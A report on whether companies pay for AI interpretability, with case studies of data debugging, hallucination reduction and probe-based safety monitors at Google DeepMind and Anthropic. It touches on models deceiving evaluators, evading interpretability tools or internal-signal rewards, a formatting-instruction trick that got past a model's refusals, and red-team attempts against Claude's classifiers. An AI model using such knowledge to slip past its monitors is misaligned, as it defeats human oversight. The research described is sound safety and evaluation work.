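# Commercial demand for AI interpretability and what it leaves for safety-motivated funders

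## Background: interpretability, neglectedness and alignment difficulty

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Companies that build or use AI may fund it because it improves their products or reduces their costs. Some philanthropists and governments fund it to reduce large-scale risks from AI, such as a very capable system pursuing goals its developers never intended. Both kinds of funding already support some of the same research. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field's unsolved questions on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and its contributors include academics and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability startup Goodfire.

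Safety-motivated funders therefore have to ask what a grant adds to work that companies might pay for themselves. The answer depends partly on how hard alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, turns out to be.

### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. To process a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and passes them through many layers, combining them with the weights at each layer, to produce probabilities for the next word. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

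The company that owns a model can look at every one of these numbers, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that this access gives no usable insight into how the model reasons. In ordinary software, programmers choose each line of code. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because developers set the conditions but do not design the structure that emerges, and they find it hard to explain.

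Studying a network neuron by neuron sometimes works. In image models, researchers found a neuron that responds to cars and traced how it combines signals from neurons that detect wheels in the lower part of the picture. But most neurons in language models turned out to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

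Even a small network can solve a problem in a way researchers don't expect. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method built from Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to identify the parts of a network and how they combine to produce behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as more precise control. Prediction is the much more demanding standard, so a company could be satisfied with a practical fix long before anyone could predict the model's behaviour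 in a situation it has never encountered.

### One wrong answer and three tools

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a medical chatbot that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, adding that a friend says it is. The chatbot agrees with the friend, when it should have warned that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The developer would like to know whether the model lacks this information or has it and fails to use it.

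A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a concept or behaviour. Here they would collect thousands of questions about pairs of drugs, label each pair as dangerous or harmless, and record the activations at some layer. If *x* is the list of activations for one question, the simplest probe computes a weighted sum, *w·x + b*, and converts it into a probability that the pair is dangerous. Training finds the *w* and *b* that best separate the labelled examples. A high probability on the warfarin question would suggest that the model contains the information and that the error arises later in its computation.

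A probe that identifies dangerous drug pairs from a model's activations would only suggest that the model represents drug interactions. Probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, and they need carefully chosen data. If warfarin appeared mostly in the dangerous pairs, the probe may have learned only to recognise the word. Someone also has to think of a concept before training a probe for it.

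A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of suspects. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features, many of which people can label. In symbols,

*x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

where each *d* is a direction in the space of activations (a fixed pattern across neurons) and each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present. There are usually many more patterns than neurons. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of *x* and penalises the use of many patterns at once, so that for any given input nearly all the *f* values are zero. On the warfarin question, the active features might include "blood thinners", "headache" and one that fires whenever a reply endorses the user's stated belief. That last feature gives the developer a hypothesis nobody had to supply in advance.

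The lists of features found in real models are large but incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to help label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The developer could subtract some multiple of the "endorse the user's belief" pattern from *x*. If the chatbot now warns about bleeding, that is evidence that the pattern helped to cause the error, which neither the probe nor the autoencoder could establish alone. If nothing changes, that is evidence against the hypothesis. Steering can also serve as a repair, but it is imprecise, and the altered chatbot might start contradicting users who are right. In Anthropic's public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, turning up a model's "Golden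 Gate Bridge" feature made it mention the bridge in unrelated conversations.

All three are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. In the warfarin case, an obvious black-box test is to delete the sentence about the friend and ask again. This takes almost no effort and might give the developer most of the information they need. Much of the commercial case for interpretability depends on how often such an easy substitute exists.

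Safety funders hope interpretability will help with problems such as deception and power-seeking. Delaney and colleagues describe work that located features for both in a language model and showed that turning certain features up or down changed the model's behaviour. The researchers who did this work considered its safety use plausible but undemonstrated.

### Neglectedness, now and later

Funders who compare problems often use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to the wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in 2014. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls the three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good solving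 the problem would do. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives relative to what it could usefully absorb, and people estimate it from current spending or staff.

With suitable units the factors multiply to give the quantity a funder wants:

*good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)*

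The last term measures neglectedness. A grant of $1 million raises the resources of a $10 million field by 10 percent and those of a $1 billion field by 0.1 percent. If returns diminish logarithmically, which 80,000 Hours considers the most likely pattern, each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress, and the grant does a hundred times more in the smaller field, other things being equal. This reasoning fails where returns do not diminish. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work changes the value of more work, which also covers constant or increasing returns.

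Multiplying the factors looks more exact than it tends to be in practice. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that the product equals expected value only under idealised definitions, and that people probably do not apply the factors that way. How an evaluator defines the problem can also change the result by itself. The field looks crowded if they compare every dollar that companies spend on explaining models with the narrow problem of catching deceptive AI, and empty if they count only grants with "safety" in the title. 80,000 Hours asks evaluators to use the same definition of the problem for scale and neglectedness, which rules out both approaches. Linsefors (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, adds that a problem can attract plenty of money while the effective ways of solving it attract little.

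Neglectedness is also hard to judge because current commercial spending may be a poor guide to future spending. Suppose nobody is now building a certain tool for inspecting models, but safety will require it in 2030 and a company would build it for its own reasons in 2028. Judged by current spending, the tool is completely neglected, yet a grant would bring it forward by two years at most. Conversely, a well-funded line of work may lose its backers when a company changes strategy, and a funder who stayed away because it seemed to have enough money would have misjudged it.

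80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for future effort, beyond trying to consider where resources are heading and avoiding extreme scores. When it scores neglectedness, it usually leaves out the indirect work of groups with other motives. It corrects for that work under solvability instead, because for-profit companies may already have tried the promising approaches. It also suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors would solve the problem, and who would step in if a given person did not.

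The relevant quantity for a grant is displacement, the share of the funded work that others would have done anyway, in time to matter and in a usable form. A company's interpretability method does not count as displacement if the company finishes it after the dangerous system is already in use, or keeps it private when outside researchers need it.

### How hard alignment might be

The amount of interpretability that AI safety requires depends on facts about future AI that nobody yet knows. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI system does much of the rating according to written principles.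 In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system that is broadly more capable than people, and the right course is not to build it. Within the intermediate scenario, Anthropic expects steady refinement of methods like Constitutional AI to achieve a lot in "medium-easy" cases and considers mechanistic interpretability its most promising approach in "medium-hard" ones.

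*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) offers a finer scale, expanding on a sketch by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

| Level | What would be enough | The difficulty at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique | Misuse, or reckless choice of goals |
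| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Crude goals that miss what people want |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback misses unusual cases |
| 4 | Oversight that extends beyond what unaided people can judge | Models learn to produce whatever human raters approve |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems helping to research better oversight | As at level 4, with more help needed |
| 6 | Oversight that uses advanced interpretability | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
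| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems | Systems change their internal processes to evade interpretability tools |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Abilities jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | No change to current methods suffices |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

An easy-alignment world is a possible future in which ordinary training and testing are enough to make advanced AI act as intended. It corresponds to Anthropic's optimistic scenario and to levels 1 to 3 on Martin's scale. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a 2024 follow-up to the scale, likens these levels to a high-stakes version of ordinary debugging and testing, where quick patches usually work if developers apply them consistently. Such a world can still go badly, and Martin argues that the easier alignment is, the larger the share of resources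 that should go to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics.

In a hard-alignment world, dangerous failures survive ordinary training and stay hidden from ordinary tests. Level 6 is the clearest case, because good behaviour is no longer evidence of good aims, however closely it is watched. Levels 4 and 5 lie somewhere between the easy and hard worlds, because better-than-human checks on behaviour can still remove the deception. A hard alignment problem may still be solvable, though interpretability is not necessarily the solution at every hard level. At level 7 it is not enough by itself, and at level 10 it could at best help to show that the project should stop.

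Martin acknowledges that the levels are one person's ordering. They are ranks with no fixed distance between them, and the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 seem especially large to Martin. Interpretability could also prove easier to develop than some of the techniques placed below it.

A funder also has no direct way to know how difficult alignment is. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes extremely hard behavioural tests could be safe or could be pretending to be. Anthropic thought that telling these apart would be nearly impossible by other approaches and "merely very difficult with interpretability". The company was already committed to interpretability when it made this judgement, and the tools to test the judgement did not yet exist. But if it is even roughly right, some interpretability work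 has value even if alignment is easy, because it is a way to find that out.

### The argument to be tested

The case against further grants runs as follows.

1. Interpretability earns or saves companies money.
2. Companies therefore fund it.
3. In easy-alignment worlds, the work they fund covers what safety needs.
4. So in those worlds a further grant adds little.

Premise 1 has credible support, but some people doubt it. Amodei has said that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations for decisions. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability could help companies design more useful systems, but they consider this benefit indirect because nobody knows which improvements a better understanding would make possible. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, under *ceselder's Shortform*, one participant argued that alignment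 work is already commercially useful because customers want systems that follow instructions. Another replied that mechanistic interpretability is quite unlikely to make AI more profitable. Neither gave figures. Testing the premise requires finding products and research projects in which interpretability has been commercially valuable, comparing it with cheaper tools in those cases, and checking whether laws that require explanations oblige anyone to buy it.

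Premise 2 can be tested by looking at how much investors have put into interpretability startups and how much the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, spend on their own interpretability teams. The word "therefore" also needs checking, since a lab might fund interpretability because its founders believe in it or because it attracts talented staff. Delaney and colleagues raise both possibilities. Such spending could still displace a grant today, but it would be a poor guide to what the market will sustain.

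Premise 3 depends less on total spending than on what that spending funds. Testing it means comparing the work that safety requires with the work that companies do, and identifying what companies leave out. The gaps include results they never publish and checks on their own models that they have little reason to make rigorous. The premise covers only worlds where alignment is easy, because company incentives may weaken as alignment gets harder.

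The conclusion in line 4 requires estimating what one more grant would add, after subtracting displacement, both if alignment is easy and if it is hard. A funder who does not know which is true has to weight each estimate by the probability of that case and by how much is at stake in it. The form of the grant also matters, since money for open tools or independent testing may displace less than money for work a company already plans to do.

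## Check whether interpretability pays in debugging, training and scientific discovery

If interpretability earns or saves companies money, we should be able to find cases where it solved a problem better than a cheaper method did and a customer paid for it. Three uses have an obvious buyer. Companies that train models want to find out why a model misbehaves and to keep it from learning the wrong things during training. Drug and diagnostics companies want to know what a model trained on biological data has learned that biologists haven't.

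Most of the published results discussed here come from Goodfire, which sells the tools. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its post announcing a $150 million funding round, describes a platform that the company uses for its own research and deploys with customers. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it matters who measured them and what they were compared with.

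Announcements also tend to obscure how much demand there is, because words like "partner" and "early access" can describe a demonstration, a paid pilot or a repeat purchase. A demonstration shows that a method works on a problem the researchers picked. A customer who pays for a pilot at least thinks the method might work on its own problem, but many pilots go no further. A repeat purchase means the customer saw the results and paid again, presumably because the alternatives looked like worse value.

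### Tracing a fault to its training data

Developers usually finish a language model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favor the kind marked as preferred. Dolci, the dataset the nonprofit Ai2 published for its Olmo 3 models, contains about 260,000 such pairs. If the model gets worse in some respect, any of these pairs could be responsible, so the developer is the natural buyer for a tool that identifies which ones are.

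Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, investigated a fault of this kind in an earlier model, Olmo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused harmful requests, such as to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After training, it still refused these requests on their own, but it was much more likely to comply if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

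Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. For each prompt, they ran both responses through the earlier version of the model, averaged the activations over each response and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is a direction that represents the switch. For every training pair, they then subtracted the rejected response's average from the preferred response's, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched that direction. In the top pairs, the preferred response went along with a crude or harmful request and the rejected response declined it.

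To test whether these pairs caused the fault, they removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 and repeated the preference training. Harmful answers on 120 separate prompts fell by 63 percent, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction-following or excessive refusal. Swapping the labels on the suspect pairs cut harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. Leaving out the four worst was the crudest fix and the most effective, reducing harmful answers by 84 percent, again with no loss in mathematics.

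Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with using a language model to score each answer for toxicity, and with estimating each pair's influence from gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. The probe beat both methods when they removed 30,000 pairs, but did worse than both when they removed the fewest. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model.

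Those sums leave out the cost of building the probe. Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidate prompts, sampled 100 answers to each under four conditions, and had a language model score all of the answers, around 3.2 million in total. A company might therefore save nothing if it only needs to trace a single fault, but it could save a lot if it screens every new dataset for the same fault.

This method also requires knowing which fault to look for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find unanticipated faults before preference training began, an approach Goodfire calls predictive data debugging.

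1. Run both answers in every pair through the model with a sparse autoencoder attached, and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, because an autoencoder often splits one behaviour into many narrow features. Group the pairs by the subjects their answers deal with.
3. For each group of pairs, calculate how much more often a group of features appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset, which removes general effects such as preferred answers being longer.
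4. Keep the effects that point the same way in two separate halves of the data, rank them by size, and have a language model draft a description of each for people to check.

A second version starts from a type of prompt and looks for what its preferred answers have in common. Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Dolci and compared the predictions with how the model changed. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation across groups of features (R² = 0.9). For behaviours tied to particular prompts, the figure was 58 percent, perhaps because such prompts often make up only 0.1 percent of the data.

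The higher figure doesn't measure how well a company could predict its users' complaints, because both the predictions and the outcomes were readings from a sparse autoencoder on prompts from Dolci itself. Standard safety tests, a more independent check, confirmed that preference training on Dolci weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests.

The approach did find things that a developer would be unlikely to test for. Some pairs rewarded the model for praising nonsensical physics theories, and others for adding web links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. One group consisted of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Ai2 emphasises in its own September 2026 account of the work that Goodfire could do this because the individual answers, intermediate versions of the model and training recipes were public. A company can give a contractor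 the same access to its private data, but outsiders studying a closed model rarely get it.

Finding a fault is worth more if the developer can remove it and keep the benefits of the training. Bhalla and colleagues got the best results from reward shaping, which changes the reward for an answer from *r* to

*r′ = r − λs*

where *s* measures how strongly the unwanted concept shows up in the answer's activations and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. They tried it on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two of them Olmo models. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept "much of" the accuracy that preference training had added. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's announcement, is more upbeat and describes the gain as similar to that of ordinary preference training. The paper's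 wording seems safer, since the choice of *λ* involves a trade-off between refusals and accuracy.

The fixes for narrower faults were mostly disappointing. Bhalla and colleagues targeted the physics flattery, the questionable fan fiction, the invented links and a tendency to recognise test questions. The best fix reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and even that was partial. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy in general barely changed it and eventually damaged the model's other abilities. Filtering out the fan fiction didn't stop preference training from strengthening the habit, and the researchers later found many more similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data.

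Other research on Olmo suggests that individual training examples sometimes don't explain a model's behaviour. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that when asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B picked pesto 5 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after preference training. Its choice of brands also shifted, but the favoured brand appears in only three of the preferred answers and one of the rejected ones. That leaves very few examples to trace the shift to, although indirect associations elsewhere in the data could still be responsible.

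*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after preference training. In one experiment, which needed no access to activations, the researchers trained separate models on the two main parts of the dataset. The part that produced more sycophancy paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one. Goodfire had seen little overall change in sycophancy from the same dataset, but the two teams used different tests, and probably different models, so they may both be right. Retraining on parts of a dataset is a simple substitute for interpretability, and a buyer would want the comparison to include it.

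### Changing what a model learns

Reward shaping uses internal signals to adjust an existing reward. Goodfire has also used them as the main reward, to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements by language models). Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but checking a biography means searching the web for every claim, which is too slow and expensive to do millions of times. The likely buyers of Goodfire's method are model developers and companies that use models in fields such as law and medicine, where a false statement can be expensive.

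*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of that checking with probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, labelled about five million claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate factual claims and another to estimate whether a claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma receives a separate prompt to keep, correct or withdraw it. Two more probes score the corrections and withdrawals, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely.

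The probes keep running after training. While Gemma writes an answer, the system drafts 32 responses to each suspect claim, selects one, inserts it into the text and lets Gemma continue from there. Together with the training, this reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 test questions that call for dense factual detail. Ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text, because the model makes fewer mistakes after correcting itself. The remaining 13 came from the claims that were repaired or withdrawn.

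| System | Hallucinations, compared with the original Gemma |
|---|---|
| Trained model by itself | 10% fewer |
| Original model, with probes and inserted corrections | About 31% fewer |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correction data, with probes and inserted corrections | 39% fewer |
| Training rewarded by probes, with probes and inserted corrections | 58% fewer |

Goodfire's claim to have halved hallucinations is therefore fair for the whole system but not for the model alone. More than half of the gain required no training. The fine-tuning result comes from a single run, so the gap between it and the full method is less certain than it looks in the table. Even after the 58 percent cut, a typical answer contained the equivalent of about seven false claims, down from about 17.

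Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks moved by a point or less, while the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In about 3 percent of answers, an inserted correction disrupted the text that followed. When asked about a real Supreme Court case, the model wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. The probes also mistakenly flagged about one correct claim per answer. The original Gemma left 30 to 40 percent of those claims unchanged, but the trained version altered or withdrew nearly all of them. The 58 percent figure already includes this damage as new errors.

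The strongest commercial argument is cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The $3,800 covers only running the reward system, not the millions of labels that Gemini supplied beforehand. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* post gives a lower figure, roughly $2,500 for the training run. Asking Gemma to grade its own corrections is free but did much worse. With 256 drafts to choose from, the probes picked a successful one nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did.

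Goodfire employees ran all of these tests, and Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the system could learn the same mistake and have it marked correct. The researchers audited samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A buyer would also want a comparison with a model that looks facts up as it writes, but in this study only the judge could search the web. Researchers also disagree about whether it is wise to train on internal signals at all, since a model might learn to evade them. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by reading the reward from a frozen copy of the original model.

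### Extracting knowledge from a scientific model

Scientific models can be accurate for reasons that their builders don't know. A model might detect a disease from a blood sample because it has found a biological signal, or because the patients' samples were processed in a different laboratory from the healthy people's. The company that built it would pay to find out which, and a new signal could be worth a lot to a company that develops tests or drugs.

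Researchers look for the internal features that drive the model's predictions, translate them into something people can measure, and check whether the measurement works without the model. The precedent comes from chess, where researchers including Tom McGrath, now Goodfire's chief scientist, extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A chess concept is easy to check because a player who has learned it should find better moves.

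Goodfire's best-known scientific result concerns Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente had built a model of epigenetic data, which records chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire says it examined this model and identified a new class of biomarkers, measurable signs that could help detect the disease. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that can be adapted to many tasks.

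The funding announcement gives no accuracy figure, number of patients or comparison with existing biomarkers, and it names no outside group that has repeated the finding. On this evidence, the finding is a candidate biomarker reported by the seller. To validate it, an independent laboratory would have to measure the same signal in new patients and show that it predicts Alzheimer's better than age, existing tests and ordinary statistical analysis of the same data. Showing that it is useful as a diagnostic test would also require evidence that it changes what doctors do.

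The commercial value could arrive sooner than the medical value. Prima Mente might benefit from learning that its model relies on something biological, even if the biomarker never reaches a clinic. Goodfire says it is also working with the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic to improve models and remove misleading signals. That work is closer to debugging than to discovery and may be easier to sell.

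### Why so little of the research reaches practice

Goodfire's studies are unusual in ending with a concrete change to a model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability research stops before that point. They call work actionable if its insights guide decisions aimed at something other than interpretability, and they judge it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests the result.

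They first blame incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that anyone could use it, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Interpretability also has few of the shared benchmarks that show when a method doesn't help in other areas of machine learning. The methods are another obstacle. Many studies use small models and artificial tasks, such as predicting a single word, and don't compare their results with prompting or fine-tuning. Using a method that works takes specialist knowledge and access to a model's weights, so people outside the field usually choose something simpler.

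The paper's evidence for the size of the problem is weaker than its diagnosis. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. The share could be higher elsewhere, since the workshop presumably attracted researchers who were already trying to be practical, but one reviewer's complaint is weak evidence that a paper isn't actionable. Orgad and colleagues also cite a study that found that the field's influence on other research is mostly conceptual, and that few papers credit it for a change in training or design. They accept that exploratory work has value, and some researchers, such as David Bau, defend it by arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful.

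Their checklist requires a specific problem, a named audience, a concrete action, a test in realistic conditions and a comparison with standard methods. The hallucination and data-tracing studies meet most of these requirements. The Alzheimer's announcement names a problem and an audience but doesn't report a comparison with standard methods. But a method can meet every requirement and still not sell, because the customer may have a cheaper fix or may not care enough about the fault.

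### Sorting demonstrations from sales

| Case | Who measured the result | Main comparison | Evidence of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing harmful compliance in Olmo 2 | Goodfire researchers | Language-model judge, gradient method | Demonstration |
| Predictive data debugging on Dolci | Goodfire; Ai2 retold the results | Ordinary preference training | Demonstration, then a product in early access |
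| Reducing Gemma's hallucinations | Goodfire, with Gemini as grader | Fine-tuning, self-grading | Demonstration |
| Alzheimer's biomarkers | Goodfire, on Prima Mente's model | None in the funding announcement | Partnership on undisclosed terms |

Most of these are demonstrations on open models. Ai2 says its public data made the Olmo work possible, and doesn't describe itself as a customer. In June 2026, Goodfire invited companies to sign up for early access to Silico, the product that includes predictive data debugging. Signing up shows interest but doesn't show that a company would pay. The Prima Mente project comes closest to a pilot because it involved another company's model and problem, but a partnership can be based on shared publicity or free access to data instead of fees.

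Goodfire refers to customers, has advertised for "design partners" (early clients who help to shape a product), and names Microsoft among its partners. Some of these organisations may well be paying, perhaps for the second or third time. The announcements don't show whether they are, though Goodfire would have good reason to advertise repeated renewals by well-known clients.

A funder can ask for the missing facts: what the customer paid, whether the money came from a research budget or from the team that owned the problem, what that team had used before, and whether the customer renewed after the seller's researchers stopped doing the work. Renewal at that point matters because, in a pilot staffed by experts, the customer may be paying more for their time than for their tools.

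Sales figures will also miss some of the value because companies that train models can build interpretability tools themselves, as Anthropic did when it analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude. For in-house tools, the equivalent of a renewal is a team choosing to keep using the method on successive models.

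## Compare interpretability with cheaper tools for monitoring and steering products

A company with a model in its product has to keep catching requests and answers that break the rules, and keep the model behaving as the product requires. Interpretability offers probes for monitoring and steering for control, but more ordinary methods can also do both jobs. A second language model can check every exchange for violations, and the developer can control the model's behavior by prompting it with written instructions or fine-tuning it on examples. A sensible buyer pays for interpretability only where it works better than these methods, or about as well for less money.

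The evidence is better for monitoring than for debugging, because two frontier labs have tried probes on their own commercial models and published the error rates. Most of the evidence on steering comes from academic benchmarks, and prompting usually outperforms interpretability methods.

### Why a probe costs so little

A language model computes activations as it processes text. A second model that checks an exchange has to process the same text from scratch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this could double the cost of a service if the checker is as capable as the model it checks. A probe reads activations that the product's own model has already computed, so it adds only a small calculation.

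*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little computation a linear probe needs. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer performs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate checking model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

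Only a company that runs the model itself gets this saving. A company that rents a closed model normally receives only text, so it would have to run a second, open model and apply the probe to that, which would add back much of the cost.

### Probes on Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they look a lot like ordinary security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. The team compared its probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts.

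| Detector | Weighted error | False alarms on ordinary requests | False alarms on harmless security questions | Short attack requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 25.50% | 11.37% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% |

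The weighted error combines these columns with several harder tests. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless and a product that keeps blocking its customers will fail. By this measure, the selected probe was slightly worse than Flash and clearly better than Flash-Lite, the cheaper model, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

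The simple probe's main weakness was long inputs, where it missed 99 percent of the attack requests. It averages its score over the whole text, so a few incriminating sentences in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly change the result. The selected probe scores every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It missed 3 percent of the requests and Flash missed 6 percent, although the team had trained the probe only on short texts. Training on long texts also worked but cost 22 times as much. Neither the probes nor the language models were reliable on deliberately disguised requests.

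A company can combine the two kinds of detector in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. Passing about 8 percent of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, though the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If all requests were the same length, checking 8 percent of them would cost about one-twelfth as much as checking them all, so the larger saving presumably comes from a setting that passes on fewer or shorter requests. Google drew on these findings when deploying probes in the public versions of Gemini.

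Anthropic moved to a similar design from a more expensive one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, following a written set of rules. They added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer system, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing. When the score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange, and the final decision uses a weighted average of the two scores.

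Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a "shadow" deployment alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system used one-fortieth of the computing that a Haiku-sized model would need to check every exchange, and one-eighth of what a cascade needed with a small language model in place of the probe. It used 96.5 percent less computing than their version of the older system. If the older system still added about 24 percent to Claude's running costs, the new one would add less than 1 percent.

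The saving didn't appear to weaken security in testing. Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one serious vulnerability. That is the lowest rate of any version Anthropic tested, although one vulnerability is too few to compare versions precisely.

The probe may have an advantage besides price. The mistakes of the probe and a language model overlapped less than those of two language models, so combining a probe with a model worked better than combining two models. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, but in a cascade, most of those false alarms only trigger an extra check that the customer never notices.

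### Rakuten's second model

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built a detector for this information. For privacy reasons, they trained it only on synthetic messages, and Goodfire had no access to the real messages the detector would handle.

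The probes read the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs alongside the agent's main model. Rakuten has to run this "sidecar" on every message because the probes don't reuse the main model's activations. The deployed version passes the sidecar's activations through a sparse autoencoder and then classifies each token from the resulting features.

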